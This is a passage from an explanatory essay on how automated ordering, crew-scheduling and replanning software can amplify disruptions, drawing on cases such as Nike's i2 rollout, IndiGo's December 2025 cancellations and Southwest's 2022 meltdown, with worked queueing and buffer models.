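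The link to software is more direct at Vicor, a power converter maker that was also unprepared for the same downturn. Its executives predicted demand using only a forecasting program from 1993, which extended past sales in a straight line. In CIO's *Future Results Not Guaranteed*, chief information officer Doug Richardson said this worked reasonably well in the 1990s, while demand grew steadily. In 2001 shipments "fell off the table", in the chief executive's words, and Vicor had a massive glut.

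Vicor later had its sales department make its own forecast to compare with the program's. One telecommunications customer had placed the same order every month, so the program predicted no change. A sales manager discovered that the customer was buying more of another supplier's part for the same product, asked about it, and learned that the customer was about to increase production. Vicor increased its output before the larger order came. Richardson gave no figures for the earlier glut, though. A human buyer who assumed that growth would continue would also have made the same mistake.

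### Nike loses track of its orders

Nike publicly blamed its software. The company asked retailers to order shoes six months in advance and had factories in Asia make them. In June 2000 it began using two programs from i2 Technologies, a Dallas software company, one to predict demand and the other to plan production. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which drew on court documents, the programs followed different business rules, stored data in different formats, and had trouble exchanging data with each other and with Nike's older systems. Some orders went to the factories twice and others never arrived. The demand program also deleted order data six to eight weeks after it was entered.

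The program had deleted its records of most of the goods already on the way, so it couldn't subtract them from new orders. If shoes are ordered at a steady rate and take six months to arrive, a record that goes back six to eight weeks includes only about a quarter to a third of the goods on order. The average player in Sterman's beer game took a similar share into account.

In February 2001 Nike cut its profit forecast for the quarter from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. Baseline reported that it eventually earned $97 million, at least $48 million less than forecast. Chief financial officer Donald Blair said that its planning software had not performed as expected at first. Nike had ordered too many of some shoes and had been late in ordering others that customers had already requested. Better forecasting would not have prevented the late orders, because Nike knew what its customers wanted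 but failed to pass the information on.

Shareholders sued, alleging that Nike had accepted up to $90 million worth of unpopular shoes, such as the Air Garnett II, and was short of $80 million to $100 million worth of popular ones. These figures come from the complaint, though they often appear as established facts. In *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation*, King (2002) had to treat the allegations as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. The judge dismissed the complaint because it did not adequately connect what the project's managers knew with what senior executives knew, but allowed the shareholders to file a new one.

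Nike's staff had several opportunities to limit the damage. According to the complaint, the project's managers had reported serious faults to i2 before the launch. CIO found in the court records that executives held no meetings to review the computer's forecasts. By November 2000, consultants had built databases to bypass parts of the software, and employees were moving data between the two programs by hand, sometimes every week. Nike says it had fixed the faults by then, but the wrong orders had already gone to the factories, and their effects lasted well into the following quarter.

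The two companies disagreed about whose fault it was. Bill Beecher, i2's chief financial officer, told CFO magazine that Nike had declined to use i2's standard template for the apparel industry and that the customization had strained the software. He also conceded that i2's consultants could have done better. An analyst who had spoken to people inside Nike said the company had given the software inadequate data. Nike's chairman, Philip Knight, attributed part of the poor quarter to weak footwear sales in the United States, which were unrelated to i2.

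Nike and i2 disagreed about how large a part i2 had played. An i2 spokeswoman told IT World Canada that the company's software made up about 10% of a $400 million project, or roughly $40 million (*Nike blames financial snag on supply chain project*). Nike later put the cost of the i2 system at $10 million.

Neither Nike nor its software supplier disputed that the installation had gone wrong. It is therefore the best-documented case in which ordering software contributed to a large loss, but it is a poor example of the bullwhip effect, because the software corrupted the records that connected demand to orders rather than amplifying a change in demand. In the spring of 2001, Nike moved its short- and medium-range planning for trainers to an SAP system that relied more on actual orders and less on prediction. CIO reported that people now check the results and trust the models more for reliable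 sellers than for new shoes.

### Panic buying and the glut that followed

The COVID-19 pandemic seems a good test of automated ordering because it hit thousands of retailers at once. In March 2020 shoppers emptied shelves of toilet paper and pasta. A program that extrapolates from recent sales would forecast that such a surge would last unless someone corrected it. Two years later many shops had too much stock. The American retailer Target reported in May 2022 that its inventory was 43% larger than a year earlier, and in June it announced that it would cut prices and cancel orders to reduce the excess.

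Either ordering software or cautious human buyers could have caused the glut of 2022. Software that aims to hold more stock when deliveries slow down would have ordered more during the shipping delays of 2021 and received the goods after demand had moved on. A cautious buyer would also have ordered early to be sure of having something to sell. Target itself pointed to a rapid shift in demand away from items such as televisions and kitchen appliances. A retailer's accounts show how much stock it holds but not whether software or people ordered it, so they cannot be used to tell whether software caused the glut.

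### Measurements across thousands of firms

A few case studies might reflect only bad luck or bad management. Surveys of many firms avoid that problem, but their results differ on how common the bullwhip effect is. In *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) compared the variance of what American industries took in with the variance of what they sold. They found that wholesale industries amplified the variability of demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

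In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) studied 4,689 public American companies between 1974 and 2008. About two-thirds had purchases that varied more than their sales. The average amplification was 15.8% of the variability of demand, but the median was 6.7%, so a minority of companies with large amplification pulled up the average. About half of the effect came from news that reached companies less than three months in advance.

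Studies disagree on whether the bullwhip effect, in which a firm's orders vary more than the demand it faces, shrank as companies computerized much of their ordering. Kellogg Insight's *Whipping the Supply Line into Shape* (2013) reports that the average effect was a third smaller in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. Olov Isaksson and Ralf Seifert found no significant decline among 15,000 firms over 36 years, according to IMD's *Does the bullwhip still strike?*. The average firm's orders were 90% more variable than its demand. They suggest that outsourcing, longer lead times and a greater variety of products may have cancelled out the gains from better information systems.

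Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers can measure. Fransoo and Udenio (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *The Bullwhip Effect*, point out that most studies combine all of a firm's products and customers, and often whole months or quarters, which hides variation. If a warehouse sells 100 cases a day and orders 700 every Monday, its supplier has one very busy day a week, but over a 13-week quarter the warehouse's purchases and sales both total 9,100 cases. The day-to-day swings at Tesco's depots would largely disappear from quarterly accounts.

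Researchers also lack records of orders and customer demand, so they usually estimate them from sales and inventory, which can make amplification look larger or smaller than it is. A study that includes predictable seasonal variation will also find less amplification than one that removes it. Before Christmas, for example, shops build up stock over several months, so their purchases rise more gently than their sales.

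The 2008 financial crisis let researchers study a sudden shock to many industries at once. Demand generally fell more steeply for firms far from the consumer than for those close to the consumer, as the theory predicts. Fransoo and Udenio also cite Udenio and colleagues (2015), who found that cutting inventory can amplify the effect even when firms do so in response to financial conditions rather than sales.

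Suppose a warehouse that follows an order-up-to rule sells 100 cases a day, and its managers lower the target stock level by 60 cases to save cash. That day it orders only 40 cases, although its customers are still buying 100, and the supplier sees a 60% drop in demand. Software would carry out the cut automatically, but people decided to make it. The pattern of 2008 is therefore good evidence that orders can fall much further than sales, but it does little to show whether people or software placed them.

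None of these studies compares firms that automated their ordering with firms that did not. Software, better forecasts or different contracts might explain a decline in the bullwhip effect after 1995. Even without an overall decline, software might have helped some firms and harmed others.

From 2000, the construction-equipment maker Caterpillar shared sales data with its suppliers, required written plans for responding to swings in demand, and promised not to change an order for three months after placing it. These measures reduced its bullwhip effect by 95%, according to Kellogg Insight. Caterpillar introduced them as a package, so it is unclear from this figure which one mattered most, but all of them gave suppliers more information or more time.

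### When the software stops

The risk of amplification has to be weighed against the disruption when ordering software is unavailable, because shops still need to order stock. In 2025 cyberattacks caused such disruption at two large companies. One was United Natural Foods, the main distributor to the American grocery chain Whole Foods, which discovered intruders in its network on 5 June and took systems offline. Without them it could not fill orders normally, and some shops had bare shelves. The company used workarounds while it restored electronic ordering over the following weeks. It later estimated that the attack had reduced its sales by $350 million to $400 million.

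The British retailer Marks and Spencer had suffered a similar attack in April. It lost food sales because products were missing from its shelves, and it told investors in May that manual processes had added to its waste and logistics costs. It expected the attack to reduce operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings.

Those totals overstate the value of automated ordering because Marks and Spencer also stopped taking online orders for about six weeks, and United Natural Foods had trouble with far more than deciding what to buy. Losing the software abruptly is also harder to handle than a planned return to manual ordering, since a company that has automated a task may no longer employ enough people who can do it. Still, the two attacks show that a large grocer could not cure the bullwhip effect by switching the software off. Tesco instead kept its automated system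 and changed how strongly it reacted.

Tesco also provides the main evidence that ordering software amplified swings in demand in practice, since changing its ordering rule reduced the swings as the mathematics predicts. Lexmark provides weaker evidence of the same effect. The evidence is much weaker for the large losses of 2001. Shortages and the incentives they created explain most of what happened at Cisco, and faulty records caused Nike's ordering errors. It is still unclear whether automation generally makes orders more erratic than human buyers would. Answering that would require daily order records from similar stores that switched to software at different times while their lead times and contracts stayed the same.

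## How optimized schedules lose their slack

The tomato warehouse keeps safety stock because its objective function includes a 19-cent penalty for every case it is short. Models for scheduling crews and aircraft often have no comparable penalty for disruptions. *Robust flight schedules through slack re-allocation* (Chiraphadhanakul and Barnhart, 2013) points out that most conventional airline scheduling models ignore unplanned events to limit complexity. Such models include the cost of slack but none of its benefit.

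### Why the cheapest plan has no reserves

In the crew formula from the first section, a reserve crew on standby in Denver is a work sequence $j$ that includes no flights, so $a_{ij}$ is 0 for every flight $i$. Choosing it adds $c_j$ to the total cost without staffing a flight, so the cheapest plan never includes it, however small $c_j$ is. Long connections also disappear, because a crew that waits 90 minutes between flights could often fit in another flight if it waited only 40, and the airline would then need fewer crews.

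Adding disruptions to the objective helps only if the estimates of their probability and cost are accurate. Suppose the standby crew costs $3,000 a day, a snowstorm strands a working crew on 2% of days, and the resulting cancellations cost $200,000 each time. Without the standby crew, the expected loss is $4,000 a day, so the standby crew is worth keeping. If the model counts only the first cancelled flight, at $50,000, the expected loss falls to $1,000 a day and the solver drops the standby crew.

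The 2% is also hard to estimate, because it amounts to about seven days a year and a quiet year might have only three. A planner who updated the estimate after a quiet year would put the expected loss at about $1,600 a day and would also wrongly remove the crew. *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems* (Moran, Pijpers and colleagues, 2023) argues that human operators also come to see safeguards as unnecessary, and dismantle them, when a system has run smoothly for a long time. The economist Hyman Minsky explained recurring financial crises in much the same way.

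### Waiting times near full capacity

Removing slack often does little harm at first, which makes it tempting to remove more. A simple queue shows how abruptly that can change. Suppose an airport has one de-icing truck, which takes 10 minutes per plane on average. Its utilization, $u$, is the share of time it is busy. If planes arrive at random and the service times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before service, measured in service times, is

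$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

A plane waits an average of 10 minutes at 50% utilization, 40 minutes (4 service times) at 80%, and more than three hours (19 service times) at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% lets the airport de-ice 19% more planes, 5.7 an hour instead of 4.8, but makes the average wait nearly five times as long.

The formula gives a long-run average for a single server. If every plane took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply as utilization approached 100%. If the planes also arrived at perfectly even intervals, none would wait, even at 95% utilization. A timetable describes this last case, so a planner who looks only at the timetable cannot see the problem.

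The same fraction also determines how long it takes to recover from a breakdown, using only the average rates. If the truck is out of service for an hour at 80% utilization, 4.8 planes build up. The truck can serve 1.2 planes an hour more than arrive, so it needs 4 hours to clear the backlog. At 95%, 5.7 planes build up, the spare capacity is 0.3 planes an hour, and the backlog lasts 19 hours. Most airports are quiet at night, so the truck can catch up then. An airline that schedules many night flights loses some of that recovery time.

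### Slack in the expected places

An optimizer that accounts for disruptions will put its slack where it expects them. Carlson and Doyle studied the consequences in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), using a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square is either empty or holds a tree. One spark lands on a square, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after the spark.

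A randomly planted forest has its highest yield when about 59% of the squares have trees. Above that density, most trees belong to one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy it. Carlson and Doyle instead used an algorithm to plant the trees one at a time, always in the square that most increased the expected yield, given where sparks were likely to land. The algorithm left lines of empty squares as firebreaks, close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare, and reached yields above 90%.

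The designed forest is fragile in ways that the random one is not. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through it to the next block. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, many hit the large blocks that have little protection. In a random forest, neither a few misplaced trees nor a change in where the sparks land affects the distribution of fires.

An airline dividing six reserve crews between two hubs faces a similar choice. Suppose it expects 80% of storms to hit the northern hub and 20% the southern one, and a storm cancels 100 flights divided by the number of reserve crews at that hub. If the forecast is right, the best division is four crews in the north and two in the south, which averages 30 cancellations per storm, 3 fewer than an even split. If 80% of storms hit the south instead, the optimized plan averages 45 cancellations, 12 more than the even split, which still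 averages 33.

The forest model assumes a known distribution of sparks, one spark at a time and a planner who controls every square. Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not realistically represent any specific system. *Re-inventing Willis* criticizes a separate claim, that optimization explains why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. It objects that a generalized version of the model produces the power law only because other power laws are among its assumptions. That objection to the statistics is fair, but the fragility does not depend on the power law, which Carlson and Doyle themselves call the least important of the model's features.

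One proposed remedy is to aim for less than the highest yield. A forest planted a little less densely produces less timber but has room for extra firebreaks.

### A threshold for time buffers

The forest model concerns where to put slack. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, asked how much a schedule needs in total. In their model, every task waits for $K$ tasks from the previous round, as a flight may wait for an aircraft, pilots and cabin crew that arrive on three different planes. The delay of task $i$ in round $t$ is

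$$\tau_i(t) = \max\!\left(0,\ \max_j \tau_j(t-1) - B\right) + \varepsilon_i(t)$$

The task inherits the delay of whichever predecessor $j$ is latest, minus a time buffer $B$, and then picks up a new random delay $\varepsilon_i$ of its own. If the new delays follow an exponential distribution and time is measured in units of their average, there is a critical buffer $B_c$, given by

$$B_c\, e^{\,1-B_c} = \frac{1}{K}$$

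Above this value delays die out, and below it the average delay grows by $B_c - B$ in every round, without limit.

Suppose new delays average 10 minutes. A flight that depends on one earlier flight needs a 10-minute buffer to offset the average new delay. A flight that depends on three needs 33 minutes, because it has to wait for the worst of three delays. With 35-minute buffers, the airline recovers from every bad morning. If it trims them to 30 minutes, the average delay grows by about 3 minutes every round. Cutting the first few minutes from a generous buffer may do almost no harm, so planners get little warning from experience of where the threshold lies. When buffers are just above the threshold, delays of all sizes spread through the model, and their size is unrelated to the disturbance that started them.

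The model makes strong assumptions. Every task has the same buffer and draws its predecessors at random in each round, new delays are independent of one another, and nobody cancels or reroutes anything. An airline usually has a night to recover after a handful of rounds, and it can keep a crew with its aircraft so that a flight depends on fewer others. But the model also leaves out events like storms, which delay many flights at once. Moran and colleagues also ran the model on real networks, but these recorded who met whom at a high school and a workplace, so the results do not show that airlines or supply chains have such a threshold.

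Later work suggests that flexibility can replace some of the buffer. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models supply chains and finds that when firms can switch suppliers quickly, the threshold moves and the fragile state can even disappear. Swapping crews between flights might do something similar for an airline, if the crews are in the right place and have working hours left.

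Moran and colleagues expect real systems to operate close to the threshold because buffers cost money. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) adds that short-sighted cost-cutting by individual firms could unintentionally push a whole system over it. Both arguments rest on incentives, and testing them would require detailed records of buffers and stocks, which firms rarely publish.

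### IndiGo in December 2025

In December 2025, the flight schedule of IndiGo, India's largest airline with more than 60% of the domestic market, collapsed. Unusually, a regulator formally named too much optimization as a cause. Indian authorities had announced stricter duty rules in January 2024 to reduce pilot fatigue. According to the German broadcaster DW, the rules raised the weekly rest period from 36 to 48 hours and cut a pilot's maximum night landings from six to two. They took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. Civil aviation minister Naidu told parliament that the airline had promised full compliance and confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule (*Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, 2025).

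The longer rest alone cut the hours outside weekly rest by 9%, from 132 to 120. Pilots fly far fewer hours than that, so the 9% is not an estimate of IndiGo's lost capacity. But if a queue at 88% utilization lost 9% of its capacity, its utilization would rise to 97% and the average wait would grow from about 7 service times to 30.

Disruption began within weeks, and IndiGo cancelled 1,232 flights in November, partly because it was short of crew, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo disruptions* (2025). By 4 December it was cancelling 170 to 200 flights a day. IndiGo admitted to the regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), that it had underestimated how many crew members the second phase would require, according to News On AIR's *DGCA Reviews IndiGo After Major Flight Disruptions* (2025). It later said that poor punctuality had left fewer crews available, Asianet Newsable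 reported. The disruption cascaded because a late flight can use up its crew's permitted hours and leave the next flight without a crew.

On 5 December IndiGo deliberately cancelled much of its schedule to reposition crews and aircraft and relieve crowded airports, which it called "rebooting" the network. Southwest Airlines had made a similar cut in December 2022. DW reported that IndiGo cancelled about 1,000 flights that day, including every departure from Delhi, and that the government suspended the new weekly rest rule that evening. According to Naidu, the airline operated only 706 flights on 5 December but soon recovered to more than 1,800 a day. Part of the slack for this recovery came from reducing pilots' rest.

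Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. Patel reported in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* that the airline cancelled more than 4,200 flights from 1 to 9 December.

The DGCA published its conclusions in January 2026 in a statement relayed by Republic World's *IndiGo Slapped With Rs 22 Crore Fine Over Massive Flight Disruptions*. It attributed the disruptions primarily to "over-optimisation of operations", inadequate preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in "system software support", and shortcomings in management and operational control. IndiGo's overriding focus on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the network had greatly reduced the buffers in its rosters. The airline had designed the rosters to maximize duty periods and left little margin for recovery.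 It also relied increasingly on moving crews as passengers and on swapping aircraft between flights. Both practices save money when flights run on time, but they make each flight depend on more of the others.

IndiGo gave a different account. In its first reply to the aviation regulator, the DGCA, it blamed the "compounding effect" of technical problems, the change to the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new duty rules, according to Outlook India's *IndiGo Tells DGCA Cancellations Were Caused By 'Compounding Effect'*. Deccan Herald reported that the airline called this an "unfortunate and unforeseeable confluence" and said it could not yet identify the exact causes. By the summer of 2026 IndiGo had softened its wording to "partially unforeseen circumstances" and claimed that the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, according to a summary in the Competition Commission of India's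 *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026).

The DGCA's published findings do not support that claim. The duty rules were public for almost two years, and Naidu told parliament that all the other airlines were operating smoothly. IndiGo may well have been unable to predict that five problems would coincide in the first week of December, but airlines keep reserve crews because they are useful whatever combination of problems occurs.

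### What management had asked for

A solver should produce rosters like those the DGCA described if its objective rewards utilization and leaves out the cost of disruption. On that reading, the optimizer worked, and the failure was in the objective and constraints that managers chose.

The mention of software deficiencies complicates this explanation. According to Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Disruptions in Dec*, the DGCA also required IndiGo to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees. It will release 150 million of that only after the airline upgrades its digital systems and operational safeguards. The inquiry committee's full report is confidential, so the public does not know whether the software applied the new limits wrongly, lacked data or could not replan fast enough once the cancellations began.

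IndiGo went into December with a schedule it could not operate, although a planning program with correct duty limits and crew numbers would have shown weeks ahead which flights had no crew. The program's inputs may have been wrong, as IndiGo's admission about crew requirements suggests. The roster may also have covered every flight on paper but left no slack for delays, or managers may have received a warning and kept the schedule anyway. The optimization itself could have worked correctly in any of these cases.

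It is also unclear from the pilot numbers whether IndiGo had a shortage or scheduled its pilots badly. A separate review found that in November the airline employed 891 more pilots than global standards require, which points to bad scheduling (Tripathi, 2025, *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos*). ASL India puts that requirement at about 3,684 pilots, so IndiGo had roughly 4,575, a margin of 24%. But Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* reports that in January, after the regulator had cut its winter schedule by 10%, the airline put its own requirement at 2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers. Measured against that total of 4,330, the November workforce had a margin of less than 6%. The large surplus therefore depends on a benchmark that may not suit an airline with many night flights and newly restricted night landings.

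The regulator cautioned IndiGo's chief executive and warned its chief operating officer and several other managers, according to InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026), a stock exchange filing by the airline's parent company. The filing also lists penalties of 222 million rupees (about $2.5 million), most of which was a daily charge for 68 days of non-compliance with the duty rules. The chief executive, Pieter Elbers, later left, and IndiGo appointed Willie Walsh, formerly head of the airline association IATA, to succeed him, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

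### Putting a price on slack

Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had been ordered to add reserve crew. A fixed minimum like this is the simplest way to protect slack, because the solver cannot trade it away. Air France does the same with time, according to *Managing delay in tail assignment* (2026), a paper on assigning aircraft to flights. The airline plans longer turnarounds than its aircraft need, so every connection includes a buffer. But connections that seldom run late get a buffer too, which rules out cheaper plans and can leave the airline without enough aircraft for all its flights.

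Robust scheduling usually makes the buffer part of the optimization. One method is to add the expected cost of delay to the objective. Suppose a minute of buffer costs $c$, a minute of delay passed on to the next flight costs $d$, and delays follow an exponential distribution with average $m$. A delay exceeds a buffer of $b$ minutes with probability $e^{-b/m}$, so one more minute of buffer saves $d\,e^{-b/m}$ on average. It pays to lengthen the buffer until that saving equals $c$, which gives

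$$b^* = m \ln\frac{d}{c}$$

With an average delay of 10 minutes, a buffer cost of $20 a minute and a delay cost of $40 a minute, the best buffer is about 7 minutes. The $40 might cover only the delay to the next flight. If the delay also disrupts later flights and the true cost is $160 a minute, the best buffer is about 21 minutes. If the model leaves out delays altogether, the best buffer is zero.

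Another method, a chance constraint, limits how often something may go wrong, for example by requiring that no more than 5% of flights leave over an hour late. The planner has to choose that percentage but doesn't have to set a penalty for an hour's delay.

Published studies suggest that well-placed slack can reduce delays at little cost. Vikrant Vaze, David Antunes and António Pais Antunes applied a crew scheduling model to Virgin America's 2014 network of 94 daily flights between 14 American airports. Distributing buffers selectively across the schedule reduced extreme delays by 20–30% on average and raised crew salary costs by only 2–3%, according to INFORMS's *Revamped Crew Scheduling Model Cuts Airline Delays by as Much as 30%*. Airlines may be able to get some of the benefit without adding slack. Chiraphadhanakul and Barnhart adjust an existing flight schedule by moving its slack to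 where delays are most likely to spread.

Adding slack can even reduce overtime. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) compares its method with a schedule that ignores uncertainty. With its method, the number of operations delayed by more than 90 minutes fell from 3.0 per test case to 0.1, and the 95th-percentile delay fell from 626 minutes to 7. Overtime fell by 42% because the extra planned gaps absorbed overruns that would otherwise have kept staff late. The tight schedule had looked cheaper because its plan left out the overtime it would cause. However, a schedule that ignores uncertainty is an easy baseline to beat, since many hospitals already leave some time between operations.

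All these methods estimate delays from past data, so, like the designed forest, they are vulnerable to disturbances they were not designed for. Buffers fitted to Virgin America's ordinary delays in 2014 would not necessarily have helped with a new duty rule that affected every crew at once. A fixed reserve is less efficient on normal days but depends less on an accurate forecast.

An airline also has to decide whose losses to count. Missing a wedding or spending the night on an airport floor is a serious loss for a passenger, but it enters the airline's objective only through refunds, compensation, fines and lost business. IndiGo had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees by the time Naidu addressed parliament, and its share of the domestic market fell from 63.6% in November to 59.6% in December. The DGCA's fines come to about 89,000 rupees (roughly $1,000) for each of the 2,507 flights cancelled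 on 3–5 December. Adding that amount to the objective's penalty for cancelling a flight would justify very few reserve crews.

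## How replanning falls behind events

IndiGo and Southwest Airlines each ended a wave of cancellations by cancelling more flights. This makes sense when an airline can no longer replan as fast as its situation changes. The software bases each plan on a snapshot of the airline's situation. While it computes the plan, crews run out of permitted hours, planes land at the wrong airports and dispatchers cancel more flights. If the plan arrives too late, carrying it out can create more work than it saves.

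### Plans that arrive too late

Suppose a storm has scattered an airline's crews. At 8:00 the planning system records where everyone is. At 8:20 a dispatcher moves a plane from a Denver to Seattle flight to another route. At 8:40 the system, still using its 8:00 data, assigns a pilot in Denver to the Seattle flight. The pilot arrives at a gate with no plane. Schedulers now have to find the pilot another job and find someone else to fly the next morning's departure from Seattle, which the plan had assigned to the same pilot.

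A plan that takes longer to compute is more out of date when it is finished. If each assignment has a 1% chance per minute of becoming impossible, about 90% of assignments are still possible after 10 minutes of planning, but only about 55% after an hour.

Corrections can also cause further corrections, since a crew that moves to one flight is no longer available for another. If each correction makes $r$ more necessary on average, and $r$ is below 1, the total number that follows from one initial correction, including that one, is

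$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The expected number of corrections is 2 when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ reaches 1, the expected amount of work has no limit. Late plans contain more errors, which raises $r$, and the extra corrections delay the next plan even more.

Replanning more often does not necessarily help. If every new cancellation forces planners to discard a half-finished plan and start again, they may never finish one.

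### A backlog that slows its own repair

Imagine that an airline's crew desk, people and software together, can repair 60 crew schedules an hour when nothing is waiting. An ordinary day brings 40 changes an hour. Every 10 changes in the backlog cost the desk one repair an hour, because schedulers have to take calls from waiting crews and redo repairs that events have overtaken. The desk never drops below 20 repairs an hour while there is a long backlog. If $Q_t$ is the backlog at the start of an hour and $a$ is the number of new changes, the backlog an hour later is

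$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + a - \max\left(20,\; 60 - \frac{Q_t}{10}\right)$$

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. A storm raises $a$ to 100, and when it ends, $a$ returns to 40.

| Hours since the storm began | 4 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, 4-hour storm | 186 | 184 | 169 | 103 | 0 |
| Backlog, 5-hour storm | 186 | 244 | 286 | 463 | 703 |

After a four-hour storm, the desk can still repair slightly more than 40 schedules an hour, so the backlog shrinks, very slowly at first, and is gone a little over a day later. A fifth hour of storm pushes the backlog past 200, the point at which the desk repairs exactly as many schedules as come in. The backlog then keeps growing even after the storm ends and changes arrive at the normal rate. The airport's de-icing truck doesn't have this problem because it works at the same speed however long the queue is.

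Help has to come early. Ten extra repairs an hour would clear the backlog if they started as soon as the five-hour storm ended. If they started nineteen hours later, the desk would make only 30 repairs an hour and still fall behind. To shrink the backlog without help at that point, the airline would have to cut new changes to below 20 an hour, less than half the normal number.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern in networks of computers that work together. A metastable failure keeps itself going after the event that started it, called the trigger, has ended. Whatever keeps it going is called the sustaining effect. In the example, the storm is the trigger and the time lost to the backlog is the sustaining effect.

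Companies run systems that are vulnerable to such failures because doing so is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores frequent answers for fast retrieval, handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can answer. An airline that schedules its crews with no slack similarly gains efficiency but becomes more vulnerable to disruption.

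Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, although some reports had too little detail for them to be certain. Retries, in which a program repeats an unanswered request, sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

Engineers at Twitter measured how a backlog slowed a core service during a test in which they raised its load. Queued requests filled the memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory it no longer needs. That slowed the requests further and lengthened the queue. Operators eventually cut the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer than at that earlier point. The service recovered only when they restarted it.

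Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the fault lies in how components fit together, and that overload is only a symptom. Each component restores stability when it works alone, but its corrections disturb the others. They simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and receives 30, with clients that repeat a request after four steps without an answer. The server recovered from a mild surge, but after a more severe one its backlog grew without limit, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. The server was using much of its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered. Giving original requests priority over repeats can prevent the failure without extra capacity.

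### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest had two components that could disturb each other in this way. Dispatchers rerouted aircraft and passengers with an in-house program that staff called the Baker, which took little account of crews. Schedulers reassigned pilots and flight attendants separately, with a General Electric product called SkySolver. In *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (2023), Murray, who was president of the Southwest pilots' union, gave a US Senate committee a day-by-day account of what followed.

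On Tuesday 20 December, with Winter Storm Elliott approaching, managers told the union that Chicago's Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. They expected to have plenty of time to process the cancellations. By Wednesday night Denver had whiteout conditions and a temperature of −8 °F (−22 °C).

Southwest cancelled almost its entire schedule in Denver from Wednesday evening to Friday morning, and at Midway from midday Thursday to the end of Friday, according to its chief operating officer (Watterson, 2023, *Testimony of Andrew Watterson*). The two airports are Southwest's largest, and a quarter of its flight crews start and finish their work there. Crews usually work for three days at a time, so a crew that could not leave Denver on Thursday also left flights elsewhere without staff on Friday and Saturday.

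On Thursday, schedulers had already built plans for the next day when a wave of cancellations came in shortly before departure, so they had to start over. On Friday, the Baker produced a recovery plan that did not match the available crews. SkySolver worked out separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants, and these could conflict with the Baker's plan.

Over the weekend of 24–25 December, schedulers told dispatchers they could not handle more inquiries. The airline had lost track of many crews, so schedulers had to find them by telephone, and pilots spent hours on hold. Some crews had no hotel room to rest in before their next flight, which left more flights without a crew.

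Watterson said on a January 2023 earnings call, in a transcript from Equibles, that the automation could no longer repair a crew member's schedule once that person's next assignment had begun. Without up-to-date schedules, SkySolver could not assign people to flights that needed them. In the crew desk example, a backlog of 200 at 40 repairs an hour means a five-hour wait. A crew whose next assignment starts in four hours would not be repaired in time and would add to the manual work, which takes longer.

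On Monday 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights from the 27th to the 29th. That night Watterson told staff that the airline had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. Schedulers were matching them by hand. The airline returned to a full schedule on 30 December, with few problems.

Murray counted about 16,700 cancelled flights. Another 517 flights, many on routes that Southwest had cancelled, flew empty to reposition planes and crews. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. One did so for five days and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. Southwest estimated the total cost at about $825 million, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023).

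### Whether the software caused it

On the January call, Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said that the technology "generally worked as designed", CIO Dive reported. He called it a misconception that technology had caused the crisis. In Axios' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023), he said that a weather event had become a crew and aircraft routing event, so the software had to solve "problems that were already in the past". Southwest's chief information officer, Lauren Woods, similarly said in Fortune's *How Southwest's new CIO plans to rebuild the airline's technology* (2023) that the automated systems could solve problems with future flights but not with itineraries that should already have taken place.

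Murray said that outdated crew scheduling technology and processes were a cause of the crisis, and that the union had been warning about them since 2014. In October 2021, storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations because, in Murray's account, the airline could not manage its crews. But Murray put the deeper blame on managers, saying they had prepared poorly for the storm and put off replacing old systems.

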